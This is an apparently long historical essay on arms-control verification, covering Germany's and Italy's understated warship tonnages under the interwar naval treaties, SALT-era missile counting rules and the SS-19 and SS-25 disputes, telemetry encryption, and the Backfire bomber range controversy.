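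Wilhelm Süchting, a former director of the Blohm & Voss shipyard, supported him in an affidavit, writing that the bulkheads were only about ten metres apart and that the armour was, as far as he knew, heavier than in other navies. But Süchting only assumed that the notified figures came from the original plans. The draughts for "F" give this assumption some support, because they might fit an earlier, slimmer design that the navy later made fuller, but they don't fit one hull at two weights.

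Even so, the extra bulkheads and armour made the ships more powerful. Siemers stressed that these additions were defensive, but a battleship that survives more hits can keep firing longer, and the treaties counted armour for the same reason they counted guns.

The excuse about growth fails completely for "H", because Germany had not started building the ship and the navy already knew that it would displace 56,200 tons. It also fails for the *Graf Spee*, because London received its false figures after the ship was finished. For the four battleships, it could at most explain why the first figures were wrong. By February 1938 the high command had a table listing the true figures beside the notified ones, so from then on Germany was knowingly letting false declarations stand.

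Germany did not renounce the agreement until April 1939, fourteen months after the memorandum. In the cross-examination reproduced in Battleship Bismarck Website's *Grossadmiral Raeder Testimony at the Nuremberg Trials*, the British prosecutor, David Maxwell-Fyfe, asked Raeder why he hadn't told Britain that the ships had come out 20 percent heavier for defensive reasons. Raeder replied, "I cannot tell you that today." Maxwell-Fyfe then asked whether the advice from A IV was the reason. Raeder said yes, "that was intended for a future date", and added that the navy had not wanted to seem to be increasing its ships' offensive power.

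Siemers also noted that Britain and Germany had raised the limit to 45,000 tons on 30 June 1938, which he said settled the matter of the four ships. The *Bismarck*'s true size was within the new limit, so Germany could then have admitted it without revealing a ship over the current limit, but it kept the false figure.

Weapons and Warfare makes the stronger accusation, without citing a source, that Raeder ordered a ship of 45,000 tons standard from the beginning. NavWeaps lists 45,202 tons as the *Bismarck*'s "design" displacement, which is heavier than its standard displacement, so Weapons and Warfare may have confused the two.

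Raeder testified that Germany did not exceed its total tonnage until the war began, and this claim holds up better. At their true weights, the four battleships came to 146,000 tons. Siemers first put the three pocket battleships at 30,000 tons and then corrected this to about 34,000, conceding that they had not been 10,000-ton ships either. Together the seven ships weighed about 180,000 tons, just under the 183,750 allowed.

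But outsiders were adding up the declared figures. In November 1937 the United Press Association's *German Navy* reported on a Daily Telegraph article by Hector Bywater, which listed Germany's ships at the weights given in a German naval annual and found that the programme respected the 35 percent ratio. At those weights the seven ships totalled only 152,000 tons, so Germany seemed to have nearly 32,000 tons of its allowance left when it really had about 3,000. It could have begun another battleship without appearing to exceed its allowance.

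### Why Britain did not object

The British government repeated the German figures in public. In December 1936 a member of the House of Commons asked how many battleships of more than 25,000 tons Germany was building. Sir Samuel Hoare, the minister in charge of the navy, answered that the government had "official information" about two of 26,000 tons (Hansard (1936)), but this information was Germany's own notification.

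The Admiralty's technical experts did study the figures. According to Weapons and Warfare, the Director of Naval Construction thought the broad beam and shallow draught of "F" showed that Germany meant to use the ship mainly in the Baltic, against Russia. Some senior officers agreed. The inference was reasonable, and Germany's shallow rivers were another innocent explanation for the draught. The false draught therefore misled the British about the ship's purpose as well as its weight.

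By early 1937 some officers in the Naval Intelligence Division thought the Germans were probably lying about their new battleship. They argued that it was bigger, had a deeper draught and carried heavier guns than Germany had said, and that it might therefore be intended for raiding on the open ocean. They were right, but they seem to have had no measurement to prove it.

Captain Troubridge, the naval attaché in Berlin, distrusted German intentions more generally. In December 1936 he called the 1935 agreement a masterstroke of German policy and predicted that Germany would discard it, as it had its other agreements, "when the time is ripe". The warning reached naval intelligence and the commander of the Home Fleet, but not the Foreign Office. The ambassador may have thought that an attaché should keep to naval matters.

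After the *Bismarck*'s launch in February 1939, a British diplomat in Hamburg reported that it was "drawing a good deal more than she should". A newly launched ship has no fuel and usually lacks its guns and much of its equipment, so it should float well above its standard draught. A hull that sits too deep at that stage is strong evidence that the ship is heavier than declared. But the report came late. Hitler renounced the agreement two months after the launch, so Britain could no longer use it to demand an explanation.

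According to Weapons and Warfare, the British preferred not to look closely because doubts about the *Bismarck* were inconvenient while the government was trying to appease Hitler, and admitting them might have led to the conclusion that Britain should cheat too. The historian Joseph Maiolo is more sympathetic to the Admiralty. In *The Royal Navy and Nazi Germany*, he argues that its enthusiasm for naval agreements with Hitler was much more rational than earlier historians had thought. He also examined its technical intelligence on the German navy from 1936 to 1939 in *I Believe the Hun is Cheating* (Maiolo, 1996).

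There is a good case for that view. Britain also had to plan for a war with Japan, and Germany had agreed to keep its fleet at about a third the size of Britain's. Earl Beatty, who had commanded the British fleet at the end of the previous war, told the House of Lords in June 1935 that there was now one country Britain need not fear as a naval competitor. A formal accusation would have put the agreement at risk, and the Admiralty could not prove the charge without inspecting the ships. Germany could have denied it, or renounced the agreement and left Britain without the notifications as well as the ratio. Even at the true weights, German battleship tonnage was about 34 percent of 525,000 tons, so the ratio that Britain cared about most still held.

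On the other hand, the ratio probably restrained Germany less than Britain hoped. In an affidavit for Raeder's defence, Vice Admiral Lohmann said that the German navy had expected to reach its full 35 percent only in 1944 or 1945, because it was short of money, materials and shipyards. It could not have built much faster in the 1930s if the agreement had collapsed. British planners may not have known this, but it suggests that complaining was less risky than they thought.

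Britain's silence left it with inferior individual ships. It had designed the *King George V* class to 35,000 tons, and the *Bismarck* was 15 feet broader than those ships and nearly 7,000 tons over that figure. In August 1936 Winston Churchill, then out of office, complained to Hoare that it was "terrible" to build battleships at £7 million each that were not the strongest in the world. Churchill was thinking of their 14-inch guns and did not know the *Bismarck*'s true weight. By 1941 some press reports suggested that the ship was far above 35,000 tons, but according to Weapons and Warfare, the British believed until after the war that it was about the size of their own.

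### The *Gorizia* at Gibraltar

The British did get to examine one foreign ship closely, the Italian cruiser *Gorizia*. In August 1936, early in the Spanish Civil War, the ship was off Spain when aviation fuel exploded and blew out part of its bow. It went to the British base at Gibraltar for emergency repairs. According to the blog Last Stand on Zombie Island, the dockyard workers and naval staff there easily saw that it was well above its published weight and had more armour than Italy had admitted.

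Italy had signed the Washington treaty, which limited the *Gorizia* to 10,000 tons. Military Wiki's *Italian cruiser Gorizia* gives the ship's standard displacement as 11,683 tons, nearly 17 percent more. Dockyard staff can discover such an excess by measuring the hull below the waterline, inspecting armour exposed by the damage, and asking how much fuel was aboard when the ship came in. The accident gave Britain a rough equivalent of an inspection, which the treaty had not provided for.

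The officers at Gibraltar reported their finding to their superiors, but Anthony Eden, the Foreign Secretary, never raised it with Rome. The blog gives no reason. The Washington treaty had only four months left to run, so a complaint could not have achieved much. Italy had also not yet joined the 1936 London treaty, and Britain may not have wanted to give it another reason to stay out. Britain made no formal complaint about either the *Gorizia* or the *Bismarck*, although it had much better evidence against the *Gorizia*.

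### How large an understatement could pass

| Ship | Declared tons | Actual tons | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deutschland* | 10,000 | 10,600 | 6 percent |
| *Admiral Scheer* | 10,000 | 11,550 | 16 percent |
| *Gorizia* | 10,000 | 11,683 | 17 percent |
| *Bismarck* | 35,000 | 41,700 | 19 percent |
| *Scharnhorst* | 26,000 | 31,300 | 20 percent |
| *Admiral Graf Spee* | 10,000 | 12,340 | 23 percent |

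The figure for the *Bismarck* may be too low, because the 1938 memorandum gave the ship's expected weight a year before its launch. The Battleship Bismarck Website's *Bismarck Technical Characteristics* lists a standard displacement of 43,978 metric tons, or about 43,300 long tons, which would make the excess 24 percent.

Most of these ships were 15 to 25 percent heavier than their governments said. Japan's first 10,000-ton cruisers were 12 to 16 percent heavier, and the *Mogami* class was about 30 percent heavier. The largest understatement the German navy considered for "H" was 31 percent, which is close to Naval Gazing's rough estimate of how much a navy could hide by misstating a ship's draught.

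A much larger understatement would have been noticed, as Raeder acknowledged. The *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* began as two more pocket battleships of 10,000 tons. In June 1934, while Versailles still applied, Raeder asked Hitler for permission to enlarge them. Hitler at first approved 18,000 to 19,000 tons, although the navy knew that a third turret would bring them to about 26,000. He wanted the increase kept secret to avoid disturbing the coming talks with Britain. At the trial Siemers asked whether a foreign expert who saw such a ship at sea would realize that it had grown from 10,000 tons to 26,000. "Yes, of course," said Raeder. The secret only had to last until the agreement was signed, and Germany then declared the ships at 26,000 tons. It left another 5,300 tons undeclared, which were much harder to detect by eye.

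## 1972–1986: counting missiles by their launchers and types

The naval treaties limited weight, which nobody could check without measuring the ship. Satellites could count missile launchers but could not see warheads, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union chose to limit launchers. The Soviet Union had already rejected a 1964 American proposal to freeze nuclear delivery vehicles and verify the freeze with inspections (Kennedy 1983, *START*).

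The 1972 agreement, *SALT I*, barred both sides from starting to build more fixed land-based ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. This left the United States with 1,054 and the Soviet Union with 1,618. *SALT II*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history, explains that the Americans accepted the smaller number because they had more warheads, better accuracy and MIRVs. The agreement limited none of these, so it left the Soviet Union free to catch up.

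### How MIRVs separated launchers from striking power

Suppose two rival states have 100 silos each, every silo holds one missile with one warhead, and it takes two warheads to destroy a silo. If one state fires all its missiles at the other's silos, it destroys 50 silos. The attacker then has no missiles left and the victim has 50, so the attack makes no sense.

Now suppose each missile carries ten warheads. The attacker needs 200 warheads to destroy all 100 silos, and 20 missiles can deliver them. It then has 80 missiles left, with 800 warheads, and the victim has none. Each side's striking power has grown tenfold and firing first has become a great advantage, but satellite images would still show 100 launchers on each side.

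American officials applied similar arithmetic to their own silos. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) quotes a common assumption of the late 1970s that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90 percent of American ICBMs with as few as 210 of its 1,400 ICBMs. At ten warheads each, 210 missiles carry 2,100 warheads, almost exactly two for each of the 1,054 American silos.

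This was probably too pessimistic as a forecast of war. In 1972 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, thought an attack on the silos would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with existing Soviet missiles, and the Air Force thought the danger was grossly exaggerated. American submarines would also have survived to retaliate. But a country no longer needed more launchers than its opponent to threaten most of the opponent's silos.

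James Schlesinger, who became Secretary of Defense in 1973, thought negotiators should pay more attention to throw-weight, the weight of the payload a missile can send towards its targets, including the warheads, the mechanism that releases them and any decoys. In August 1974 he told Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State, that MIRVs were "a lot of crap" on missiles without throw-weight and accuracy. Throw-weight indicates how many warheads a missile could carry, or how large they could be. But as Pentagon officials had argued in 1972, better guidance would eventually make large warheads, and so high throw-weight, unnecessary. Throw-weight was another indirect indicator that technical progress could make less useful.

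### The SS-19 and the meaning of "heavy"

SALT I tried to limit the size of missiles by restricting their silos. It barred both sides from converting launchers for light ICBMs, or for types deployed before 1964, into launchers for modern heavy ones. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) explains that this was meant to keep the Soviet Union from replacing older missiles with ones like the SS-9, the largest it had.

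The agreement did not define "heavy". The Americans proposed a definition, but the Soviet delegation refused it. On the day of signing, the Americans stated unilaterally that they would consider an ICBM heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light ICBM then in service. That missile was the Soviet SS-11, with a volume of about 69 cubic metres.

The two sides did agree not to enlarge the dimensions of their silos significantly, which they took to mean by more than 10 to 15 percent. This left a lot of room, because the volume of a cylinder depends on its depth and on the square of its diameter. With an increase of 15 percent, the possibilities are:

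- depth only: 1.15, or 15 percent more volume
- diameter only: 1.15 × 1.15 = 1.32, or 32 percent more
- both: 1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 = 1.52, or 52 percent more

Paul Nitze, one of the American negotiators, told Congress in 1972 that the limit allowed the full 15 percent in only one dimension, or perhaps some combination of the two, although the text did not say so.

In early 1975 the United States established that the Soviet Union was replacing the SS-11 with the SS-19, which had a volume of about 100 cubic metres. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) reports that the new missile was 45 percent larger, but that American intelligence did not find that the Soviet Union had enlarged its silos beyond the agreed 10 to 15 percent. A missile need not fill its silo, so designers could also use some of the space around it. The SS-19 lit its engine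 in the silo in the conventional way, but compressed gas pushed other new Soviet missiles out before their engines lit, so they could use even more of the space. One analyst estimated that this method increased the usable diameter by up to half.

The SS-19 did not violate SALT I. The US government concluded in February 1978 that the missile's size was "not a violation", and noted that the Soviet delegation had made clear in the talks that it disagreed with the American definition. One party cannot bind the other by announcing how it will interpret a word. The Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984) says that Soviet negotiators had resisted a strict definition because they wanted to deploy the SS-19 as a light missile.

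The Soviet Union was exploiting the lack of a definition, which the Americans had known about when they signed. The Heritage Foundation objected that the new missiles violated the spirit of SALT I as the Americans defined it. The complaint has some force, since the rule on heavy missiles was meant to limit the payload of the Soviet force and failed to do so. But the Americans began their statement by regretting that the two sides had no common definition, so it is poor evidence of a shared understanding.

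The Americans made a similarly weak statement about mobile missiles. They withdrew a proposal to ban mobile land-based launchers and then declared that deploying any would be "inconsistent with the objectives" of the agreement.

An American paper of November 1975 in the Ford Library still listed the definition of a "heavy" missile as unresolved, but both sides later accepted one in SALT II. A missile was heavy if its launch-weight or throw-weight exceeded that of the heaviest light ICBM in service when the treaty was signed. The treaty identifies that ICBM as the SS-19, which the Americans had wanted to classify as heavy but which now set the upper limit for light missiles. The treaty also limited the increase in a silo's volume to 32 percent, which is how much the volume grows if the silo is widened by 15 percent but not deepened.

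### Taking complaints to the commission

Unlike the naval treaties, the nuclear agreements gave the parties a permanent body for complaints, the Standing Consultative Commission. American and Soviet representatives used it to discuss whether each side was complying.

In 1973 the United States noticed that the Soviet Union was building about 150 silos of a new design in its missile fields. They were cylindrical and had doors that could be blown away, much like missile silos. The Soviet Union said they were launch control centres. After more discussion in 1975 and 1976, the United States accepted this and closed the matter in early 1977. Even the sceptical Heritage Foundation thought it implausible that the Soviet Union would install 150 illegal missiles where satellites were bound to see them.

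The commission also dealt with a real breach. The Soviet Union could add submarine launchers above a certain number only if it dismantled the same number of old launchers, on an agreed schedule. By 1976 it had to dismantle 51 old launchers, and it was late with 41 of them. Soviet representatives admitted this before the Americans raised it and promised to finish by 1 June. They also agreed that no more missile submarines would begin sea trials until then. The Soviet Union kept both promises, according to the American compliance report of 1978.

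These cases were fairly easy to settle. Satellites could show whether a launcher was still there, and the Soviet Union could explain its new silos without giving up anything it wanted to keep.

### The limits in SALT II

President Jimmy Carter and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. *SALT II* (1979) set a limit on the total force and three lower limits within it.

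| Limit | What counted towards it |
|---|---|
| 2,400, then 2,250 from 1981 | All launchers of ICBMs and SLBMs, heavy bombers, and long-range ballistic missiles carried by aircraft |
| 1,320 | MIRVed missiles of all three kinds, and bombers equipped for long-range ALCMs |
| 1,200 | MIRVed missiles of all three kinds |
| 820 | Launchers of MIRVed ICBMs |

A side that used every limit in full could have 820 launchers of MIRVed ICBMs, 380 of MIRVed SLBMs, and 120 bombers with cruise missiles. Under the lower total of 2,250, it could also have 930 single-warhead launchers and other bombers. For each additional bomber with cruise missiles, it had to give up a MIRVed launcher.

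Applying the lower limits meant determining which missiles were MIRVed, a problem that SALT I had avoided. Satellites could not show what was under the nose cone.

### The type rule

SALT II solved this with a type rule. If either side had tested a type of missile with two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even if it carried only one warhead. The Soviet Union had tested the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 with both single and multiple warheads, so all missiles of those types counted as MIRVed.

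The rule worked because outsiders could observe tests much better than loaded missiles. A test missile flies thousands of kilometres while the other side's radars, ships and aircraft follow it. Analysts needed to know only whether any missile of a given type had ever released several warheads, not what was in each silo.

The treaty applied the same logic to launchers. If a silo contained or launched a MIRVed missile, every launcher of that type counted as a launcher of MIRVed missiles. Without this rule, the Soviet Union could have put SS-19s in some silos and said that others of the same design held only single-warhead missiles. The treaty also counted all ICBM launchers in the Derazhnya and Pervomaysk areas of the Soviet Union as MIRVed. It gave no reason, but this ruled out any argument over what each silo there contained. If either side built or converted a launcher later, it had to be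 clear from the outside whether the launcher was for MIRVed missiles.

The type rule could count too many missiles. Suppose a state has 300 missiles of one type and puts several warheads on only 100 of them. All 300 count towards its limit of 820, although the other 200 are no more powerful than missiles outside that limit. The state can avoid this by using a separate type, in a visibly different launcher, for its single warheads. It then has a good reason never to test that type with more than one. Under the type rule, keeping the option to add warheads to a missile used up part of a party's limit, which it had not done under the launcher count in SALT I.

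Counting missiles by type does not help when two types share most of their parts. The Soviet SS-20 had too short a range to count under SALT II, but it consisted largely of the first two stages of the SS-16, an ICBM. The Americans feared that in a crisis the Soviet Union could add the third stage and turn uncounted SS-20s into ICBMs. The treaty therefore banned the SS-16 by name, along with the production of its third stage.

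### Limits on warheads

The type rule classified each missile as MIRVed or not but did not count its warheads. SALT II limited each existing type of ICBM to the largest number of warheads its owner had tested on it by 1 May 1979. A new type of ICBM could carry up to ten, and any SLBM up to fourteen.

| Missile | Owner | Most warheads tested |
|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III (ICBM) | United States | 7 |
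| Poseidon C-3 (SLBM) | United States | 14 |
| Trident C-4 (SLBM) | United States | 7 |
| SS-17 (ICBM) | Soviet Union | 4 |
| SS-18 (ICBM) | Soviet Union | 10 |
| SS-19 (ICBM) | Soviet Union | 6 |
| SS-N-18 (SLBM) | Soviet Union | 7 |

The Minuteman III had never carried more than three warheads in service, and the United States agreed in the treaty to keep it at three.

The drafters also considered how a state might practise releasing more warheads than the treaty allowed. A missile releases its warheads one at a time, turning to aim each one. In a test, it could go through these movements ten times but release only six warheads, and its designers would still learn most of what they needed to know. The treaty therefore limited the number of release movements in a test, "whether or not a reentry vehicle is actually released".

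Under these limits, 820 SS-17s would have carried 3,280 warheads, while 820 SS-18s would have carried 8,200. In practice, the ban on converting light launchers into heavy ones kept the Soviet Union from putting an SS-18 in every silo.

SALT II did not limit missile accuracy. Early in the negotiations, the Carter administration proposed banning nearly every change to existing ICBMs, including changes to their guidance. The Soviet Union objected, and so did the Pentagon, which had its own improvements in mind. One American official said the final rules would let the Soviet Union make "endless, elegant modifications" within fixed dimensions. Each side could therefore strengthen its forces within the treaty's limits by making the same number of warheads more accurate.

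### When a missile became a new type

Each side could test and deploy only one new type of ICBM, and it had to be a light one. Any other ICBM had to be an existing type or a modification of one, so the treaty had to say how much a missile could change before it counted as new. A missile was new if it had a different number of stages from existing types, or if any stage used solid fuel instead of liquid or the reverse. It was also new if its length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 percent.

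The negotiators chose 5 percent partly because smaller changes would have been hard to detect from photographs and remote monitoring. The threshold had little to do with how much a change mattered in war.

The two governments had bargained over the exception with particular missiles in mind. The Americans first wanted to ban all new ICBMs, then asked for an exception to build the MX, which would carry several warheads. The Soviet Union wanted an exception for a single-warhead missile. It later offered to accept a complete ban, but by then the Americans no longer wanted one. Under the compromise, the new missile could carry either one warhead or several. American officials expected this to make the Soviet Union choose between two missiles it wanted.

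Once the sides had agreed on 5 percent, the Soviet delegation suggested applying it only to increases in size. This would have allowed any number of new, smaller missiles. The final rule covered decreases too, except when a missile was lighter because it carried fewer warheads, fewer decoys or less fuel.

Another provision was meant to prevent single-warhead missiles from being quickly converted into MIRVed ones. It applied to existing types with a "bus", the upper part of a missile that steers a warhead before releasing it. On these missiles, a single reentry vehicle had to make up at least half of the throw-weight, because a much lighter one might leave room for another.

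### The SS-25

In October 1982 the Soviet Union began testing the SS-24, a solid-fuel ICBM with ten warheads, and declared it to be its one new type. On 8 February 1983 it tested another ICBM, the SS-25, from the same range at Plesetsk. The SS-25 carried a single warhead and could travel on a mobile launcher. The Soviet Union said it was a permitted modernization of the SS-13, an unsuccessful 1960s missile of which it had deployed only 60.

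Both missiles had three stages and burned solid fuel, so the SS-25 passed the parts of the test that needed no measurement. The dispute was about the 5 percent limits, especially the one on throw-weight.

The American government believed that the SS-13 had only half the throw-weight of the SS-25, according to *Soviets Don't Honor SALT, but U.S. Will*, a newspaper report from 1985. Moscow replied that the Americans had underestimated the SS-13. To see how large their mistake would have to be, take the SS-25's throw-weight as 100 units. The American estimate for the SS-13 is then 50. For the increase to stay within 5 percent, the SS-13's true figure must be at least

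100 ÷ 1.05 = 95

The Americans would therefore have had to underestimate the throw-weight of the older missile, the SS-13, by nearly half. That is a very large error, but their data on the missile were weak. The Soviet Union had tested it in the mid-1960s, when American surveillance was less capable, and the Federation of American Scientists says the United States never obtained complete figures for its launch-weight and throw-weight. The treaty made the SS-13 the standard of comparison but did not record its dimensions.

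The Reagan administration's charge grew firmer between 1983 and 1985. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan said it was difficult to have "hard and fast evidence" of a violation. In January 1984 the administration told Congress that the evidence was "somewhat ambiguous" and called the SS-25 a probable violation, according to a fact sheet in the Reagan Library (1984). A February 1985 message to Congress dropped the word "probable" (Reagan Library, 1985).

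The administration argued that the SS-25 exceeded the limit on new types, and also that it broke the rules even if it was a modified SS-13, as the Soviet Union claimed. In that case, its warhead had to make up at least half of its throw-weight, and in the only test for which the Americans had data, it did not. Earlier reports put the share at between 40 and 50 percent.

The Soviet Union answered that the real warhead weighed more than half the missile's throw-weight, and implied that the test missiles had carried a lighter package of instruments instead. With data from one flight, the Americans could not rule this out. The Federation of American Scientists added that such a missile could hardly carry a second warhead anyway. Two warheads at 40 percent each would leave only 20 percent for the bus and everything else, which took up about half the throw-weight on most missiles. Smaller warheads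 might still have fitted, and by 1987 the US government expected the Soviet Union to test a version of the SS-25 that could carry several.

### What the critics made of the charge

The Federation of American Scientists thought Soviet negotiators had probably planned from the start to present a new missile as a successor to the SS-13. But it put part of the blame on American negotiators, who could have listed the missiles each side was allowed to modernize. It argued that the SS-25 did not count as a violation until someone could show a difference of more than 5 percent.

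Steven Miller, who taught defence studies at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a similar point in *SALT Shakers* (1985): "The treaty is clear; the evidence is not." No American official had said publicly how much the two missiles differed.

Critics also doubted that the missile was dangerous. A mobile missile is hard to find and destroy, so its owner has less reason to fire early in a crisis. Such missiles, with one warhead each, are also poorly suited to attacking silos, as in the example of the 100 launchers. A commission advising Reagan had recommended that the United States develop a missile of this kind, and by 1984 the administration was planning one as well as the MX, which made two new types on the American side too.

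The military argument does not settle the legal question, because a rule that allows one new type forbids a second even if the second is an improvement. Based on the public figures, the American charge about throw-weight seems more likely right than wrong, because the Soviet explanation requires such a large error. The charge about warhead weight is weaker because it depends on a single test. If Soviet officials knew that the SS-13's throw-weight was far too low, their claim was a false declaration rather than just a generous reading of the treaty.

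Senator James McClure compared Soviet conduct to that of Japan, Italy and Germany under the naval treaties, in a speech printed in the Congressional Record's *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements* (1984). The comparison is only partly fair, because the case against Germany rests on a navy file that lists the true figures beside the false ones, and the Americans had no comparable evidence for the SS-13.

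### Coded test data

The Americans measured Soviet missiles partly by intercepting telemetry, the radio signals a missile sends during a test so that its designers can see how it performs. According to the Federation of American Scientists, these signals usually fill 40 to 60 channels and include data on speed, acceleration and fuel consumption. An analyst who knows an engine's thrust and the acceleration it produces can work out the weight it is pushing. By combining channels, American analysts could calculate a missile's launch-weight and throw-weight.

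The Soviet Union could prevent this by encrypting the signals. Both countries did so in some tests, mainly to protect secrets such as the accuracy of their missiles. In the SALT II negotiations, the CIA wanted a complete ban on encryption. The Carter administration decided against one because it would also have restricted American tests. The administration was also reluctant to discuss encryption in detail, for fear of revealing how much American intelligence could pick up.

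The resulting rule allowed each side to encrypt its telemetry, except when doing so impeded verification of the treaty. It left open the main question of which channels the other side needed for verification.

Before the treaty was signed, the Soviet Union had already heavily encrypted data from two SS-18 tests, on 29 July and 21 December 1978. Some of it would have helped the Americans work out the missile's throw-weight. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told the Soviet ambassador in a note that the encryption on those dates had impeded verification. The ambassador accepted the note but did not admit that the treaty would forbid such encryption in future.

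From 1981 the Soviet Union encrypted much more of its missile telemetry. Published estimates for its new missiles, including the SS-25, ranged from 30 to 98 percent. The Reagan administration declared this a violation in January 1984. The Soviet Union said that its encryption did not impede verification. Officials said privately that the Soviet Union had offered to discuss the encryption if the Americans named the channels they needed, and that the Americans had replied that the Soviet Union already knew which channels those were.

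The Federation of American Scientists rejected most of the administration's other charges but thought this one was probably justified. It thought the administration should have named the channels, because naming those that the Soviet Union had already blocked would have revealed little. That seems right, since it is hard to prove that anything necessary is missing without saying what is missing. But a list would have told the Soviet Union which other channels it could safely encrypt, and perhaps which ones the Americans could read.

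Encryption also made the dispute over the SS-25 harder to resolve. The treaty relied on a 5 percent difference in weight, and the Soviet Union controlled the best evidence of it. In addition, the American ships that watched the impact area were reportedly out of action during at least one SS-25 test.

### A treaty that never entered into force

In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to put off its debate on SALT II. The Senate never approved the treaty, but each government said it would observe the treaty as long as the other did.

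In the American view, signing SALT II created a legal duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, a duty that lasted until 1981, when the United States made clear that it would not ratify. After that, each side had only a political commitment. The Soviet Union first tested the SS-25 in 1983, so even if the charge of a violation was correct, it broke only that commitment.

It also weakened the commission. The administration hesitated to raise SALT II there, reportedly because it did not want to legitimize a treaty it had refused to ratify, though it did bring up the SS-25 and encryption in 1983. By 1985, according to Miller, the Soviet Union was refusing to discuss SALT II complaints because the Americans would not ratify the treaty. The commission had settled the question of the 150 silos when both sides wanted to keep SALT I, but now neither had much reason to compromise. When Reagan sent Congress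 another report on violations that December, the Soviet news agency Tass called it an "anti-Soviet song and dance", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Call Arms Pact Charges New U.S. 'Song, Dance'*.

The limits still had some effect. In September 1985 the United States took a Poseidon submarine out of service for dismantling, because a new Trident submarine would otherwise have put it over the limit on MIRVed missiles. The Heritage Foundation's *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance* reports this and objects that the Soviet Union was at least 250 over the overall limit of 2,250. That excess is less serious than it sounds, because the treaty required the reductions only once it was in force.

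On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer base its forces on the SALT limits. The treaty would have expired at the end of 1985 in any case. According to the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, he gave Soviet violations as the main reason and mentioned the SS-25 and the "almost total encryption" of telemetry. The United States stayed within the limits until 28 November, when it passed the limit of 1,320 by deploying its 131st bomber equipped for cruise missiles.

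## 1974–2010: counting bombers

Bombers had troubled negotiators long before 1986, when one bomber put the United States over a SALT II limit. *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* (1980), by Croker, a US Air Force colonel, reports that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1968 to leave aircraft out of their planned talks. The Soviet Union wanted to keep its air defences off the agenda, and the Americans doubted that anyone could separate strategic aircraft from tactical ones. SALT I set no limit on bombers.

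### Why a bomber is harder to count than a missile

A bomber's range depends on its load, base, altitude and speed, and on whether it refuels in the air. The Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Backfire Bomber* (1978) reproduces a 1975 estimate of the combat radius (the distance an aircraft can fly out and still return) of the Soviet bomber NATO called the Backfire. The estimate was 6,000 km if the bomber stayed at high altitude, and 4,250 km if it flew low for part of the flight, as bomber crews did to avoid radar. Both figures turned out to be far too high, but flying low does reduce a bomber's range by roughly that proportion.

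A bomber carrying more weapons may also have to carry less fuel. Croker lists figures from Western reference works that put the Backfire's empty weight at 114,790 pounds, its maximum fuel at 150,110 and its maximum weapons load at 22,075. These add up to about 287,000 pounds, but the maximum take-off weight was only 270,000. On those figures, a Backfire with a full weapons load had to take off about 17,000 pounds short of full fuel.

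The same airframe can also do several jobs. The Soviet Union used one design as both a bomber, the Tupolev-95, and a submarine hunter, the Tupolev-142. It also turned some of its Myasishchev bombers into tankers.

A missile can stand in its silo for years with its warheads on, but ground crews usually load a bomber shortly before it flies, so an observer who finds a bomber empty learns almost nothing about what it could carry the next day.

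### How far could the Backfire fly?

The Backfire, or Tu-22M, had two engines and wings that swung back for high speed. An American satellite photographed it in 1969, and it entered service in 1974. That November, President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok on a limit of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers for each side. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* summarizes the framework. Kissinger told reporters that the Backfire was not a heavy bomber. Senator Henry Jackson wanted the Soviet Union to count about 50 Backfires, because they might reach the United States on a one-way mission.

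American intelligence agencies could not agree on the range. The figures below come from The Space Review's *The Backfire bomber controversy*.

| Estimate | Nautical miles | Kilometres |
|---|---|---|
| US Air Force, 1976 | 5,400 | 10,000 |
| CIA and State Department, 1976 | 3,525 to 4,150 | 6,500 to 7,700 |
| Actual range, known after the Cold War | 3,700 | 6,800 |

Analysts measured the fuselage in satellite photographs, worked out how much fuel would fit inside, and made assumptions about the engines and the flight. The CIA said the earlier, higher estimates all assumed that fuel filled most of the available space, that the engines were improved versions of those on a supersonic airliner, and that the aircraft took off and cruised with ideal aerodynamics. The CIA dropped these assumptions because of new intelligence. An intelligence officer wrote in August 1976 that "the answers one gets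 are determined to a large extent by the assumptions".

The assumption about fuel mattered a great deal. The published figure was 150,110 pounds, or about 68 metric tons. Bill Sweetman, a British aviation writer, traced a grainy magazine photograph of the aircraft and calculated that it held 50 tons. The thin outer wings had little room for fuel, and tanks too far forward would have upset the balance. In 1992 a fact sheet from the Tupolev design bureau gave 54 tons, so the published figure was about a quarter too high.

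By then the estimate had long been a political matter. In September 1976 the magazine *Aviation Week* alleged that the CIA had manipulated its study. George Bush, the agency's director, replied in *Letter to the Honorable Howard H. Baker, Jr. from George Bush* (1976) that nobody had ever suggested to him that he slant intelligence, and that his analysts would resign before doing it. An engineer at McDonnell Douglas, which analysed the bomber for the CIA, made an accusation in the other direction. He told Sweetman that the head of Air Force intelligence had threatened the company's F-15 fighter contract unless it changed its numbers. That story rests on his account alone.

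### One-way missions and American aircraft in Europe

Even the correct range, 6,800 km, would not have settled whether the Backfire was a heavy bomber. It could fly the 5,500 km that made a missile intercontinental, but only one way. On a round trip it had to turn back after 3,400 km. Donald Rumsfeld, Ford's last Secretary of Defense, said Backfires could reach virtually all of the United States on one-way missions and land in third countries. He relied on the range estimates of the time, and the true range put fewer targets within reach.

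The bomber also had a probe for refuelling in flight, which would have extended its range considerably, but the Soviet Union had few tankers. The American delegation's first estimates left refuelling out because the US bomber force relied heavily on tankers and Washington did not want to discuss them.

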